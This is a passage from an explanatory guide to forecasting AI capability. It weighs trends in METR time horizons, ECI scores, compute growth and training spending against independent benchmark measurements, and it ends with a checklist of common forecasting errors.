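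The 87% forecast was somewhat too high. The best SWE-bench Verified score was about 75% in August 2025, according to a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), and Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The error of about 6 points is smaller than the method's typical error in earlier tests. The group expected models to reach expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026, though its 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Those tasks differ from RE-Bench, but the result suggests the central forecast was about right.

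Compute deserves more weight in forecasts several years ahead, because the trend in measured performance may depend on continued growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much slower compute growth would affect that trend. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and the supply of compute for experiments limits how fast methods improve. The model assumes that training runs and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute.

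Under these assumptions, if compute and time horizons have both grown at steady rates, future growth follows a simple rule:

future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute)

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so if compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, its rate would halve. The time horizon would take twice as long to double.

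Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differed in compute but not in method. Time horizon rose with compute by a similar proportion in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation. The gains levelled off slightly among the largest models. Correcting for how developers divided compute between model size and training data improved the fit to 95%. Most of the time horizons were converted from benchmark scores, so the evidence is indirect.

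The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. The model predicts that AI will reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, four years later than if compute kept growing at its past rate. At 80% reliability instead of 50%, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

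These dates now look too late. The forecast started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, about half the current pace. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a one-month time horizon around September 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. The slowdown would then delay only longer time horizons, such as several years.

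The assumption that compute alone limits research is also in doubt. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra research labour, much of it by AI, roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims that compute limits progress. It doesn't rule out a later limit, or methods that work only in ever larger runs. Tadepalli's objection also applies here, because Anthropic may have increased its research compute at the same time.

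In a version of Whitfill and colleagues' model where labour also matters, the proportional rule holds only if labour slows along with compute. If AI systems do more and more of the research, labour may keep growing quickly while compute slows. A forecaster looking three or more years ahead should therefore expect a compute slowdown to reduce capability growth, but by less than the proportional rule implies. Multi-year compute commitments and the financial condition of lenders are weak evidence about the next model, but they are useful in this longer forecast for judging whether a slowdown is coming.

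### Step 4: after release, let measurement replace spending

Spending on training can improve a model's performance only by changing the model, so once independent testers have measured that performance well, the cost of the training run adds very little information about it.

In the worked example, one measured score removes most of the spending report's effect on the forecast. The forecast before release was 185, with an 80% interval of about 5 points either way. Suppose the model then scores 180, and this score is as precise as Claude Fable 5's, whose 90% interval was about 3 points either way. If the two numbers are weighted by their precision, the measurement gets about four-fifths of the weight and the combined estimate is 181. The spending report added 1.3 points to the original forecast, but it adds less than 0.3 to the combined estimate.

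*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's new statistical method for the index, which gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, the index gave Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Spending figures could not separate these three leading models as precisely.

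Spending is still of some use as evidence when performance measurements are poor, most clearly when only the developer has tested the model. The developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, so the published scores are likely to overstate the model's capability. If those scores are far above both the trend and what the compute implies, a forecaster should raise the forecast only part of the way towards them until outsiders have tested the model.

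Saturated benchmarks are another exception, because a perfect score shows only that a model's ability is above some minimum. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that perfect scores cause problems even for an index built from many benchmarks.

METR's older tasks were nearly saturated when it tested Claude Opus 4.6, and the 95% interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 implied a 95% interval with about a 10-fold range. The trend forecast, made months in advance, was about as precise as the measurement of a finished model. In such a case, the forecaster should give the two similar weight.

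Faulty or leaked questions can be worse than saturation, because they bias a score without making it look uncertain. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If a model does much better on old public questions than on new ones, its score on the old questions is a poor reason to abandon the earlier forecast.

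A weak test setup can understate what a model can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must figure out how unfamiliar interactive environments work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The model was the same in both tests, so its training spending can't explain any of the difference.

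Both scores are valid. The standard setup is better for comparing developers, while the adapted one shows more of what the model can achieve with suitable tools. Pimpale and colleagues faced the same problem on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with their simple tools and 62% with the best public setup. A forecast should name the setup in advance, because changing it can affect the score more than moving to a new generation of model.

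Good benchmark scores may also not carry over to ordinary work. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet do its staff's jobs. By the November test, described in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the best ECI score had risen by 5 points, but the result was much the same.

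METR found a similar gap on tasks that require judgment. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI notes that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

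The gap may be very large when measured in hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison shows that a model with a time horizon of 27 hours can't necessarily take over 27 hours of someone's job. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the companies' everyday work is much messier than those tasks.

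A training budget is an even less direct measure of the quality of a model's research articles than a benchmark score is. A better way to predict performance at a particular job is to test successive models on samples of that job and extend the trend.

### A checklist and some common errors

1. Name the model, the measure, the test setup and the date by which the result must appear.
2. Write down a trend forecast with an interval before reading the spending news.
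3. Find out what the money covers, and estimate the compute of the final run.
4. Divide the growth in training compute by the usual growth over the same period, and convert the result into points.
5. Reduce the adjustment to allow for error in the compute estimate. Halving it is a reasonable default.
6. Check whether a change of method explains an unusually large or small run.
7. After release, replace the forecast with independent measurements as they arrive.

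The most tempting error is to count spending twice by adding the whole benefit of a larger run to a trend that already includes ordinary growth. In the worked example, this would have raised the forecast from 185 to 193. Also treating the entire $12 billion as the cost of the final run would have raised it to 199, 15 points above the trend.

One record score is also too little evidence of a new trend. Fable 5.2 may be the start of faster progress, but forecasters have to consider that they noticed it because it was unusual. Raising the forecast's starting point to its score already gives it a lot of weight, and forecasters should wait for results from more models before they assume a steeper slope.

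A model's name is no guide to its scale or capability. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5.1 scored about the same on the ECI as GPT-5, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 scored 8 points more than Fable 5.1, a gain that normally takes the best models about seven months. Developers can choose the next number for marketing reasons, so a forecast about "GPT-7" should specify whether it covers the model OpenAI gives that name or the best model OpenAI releases by a given date.
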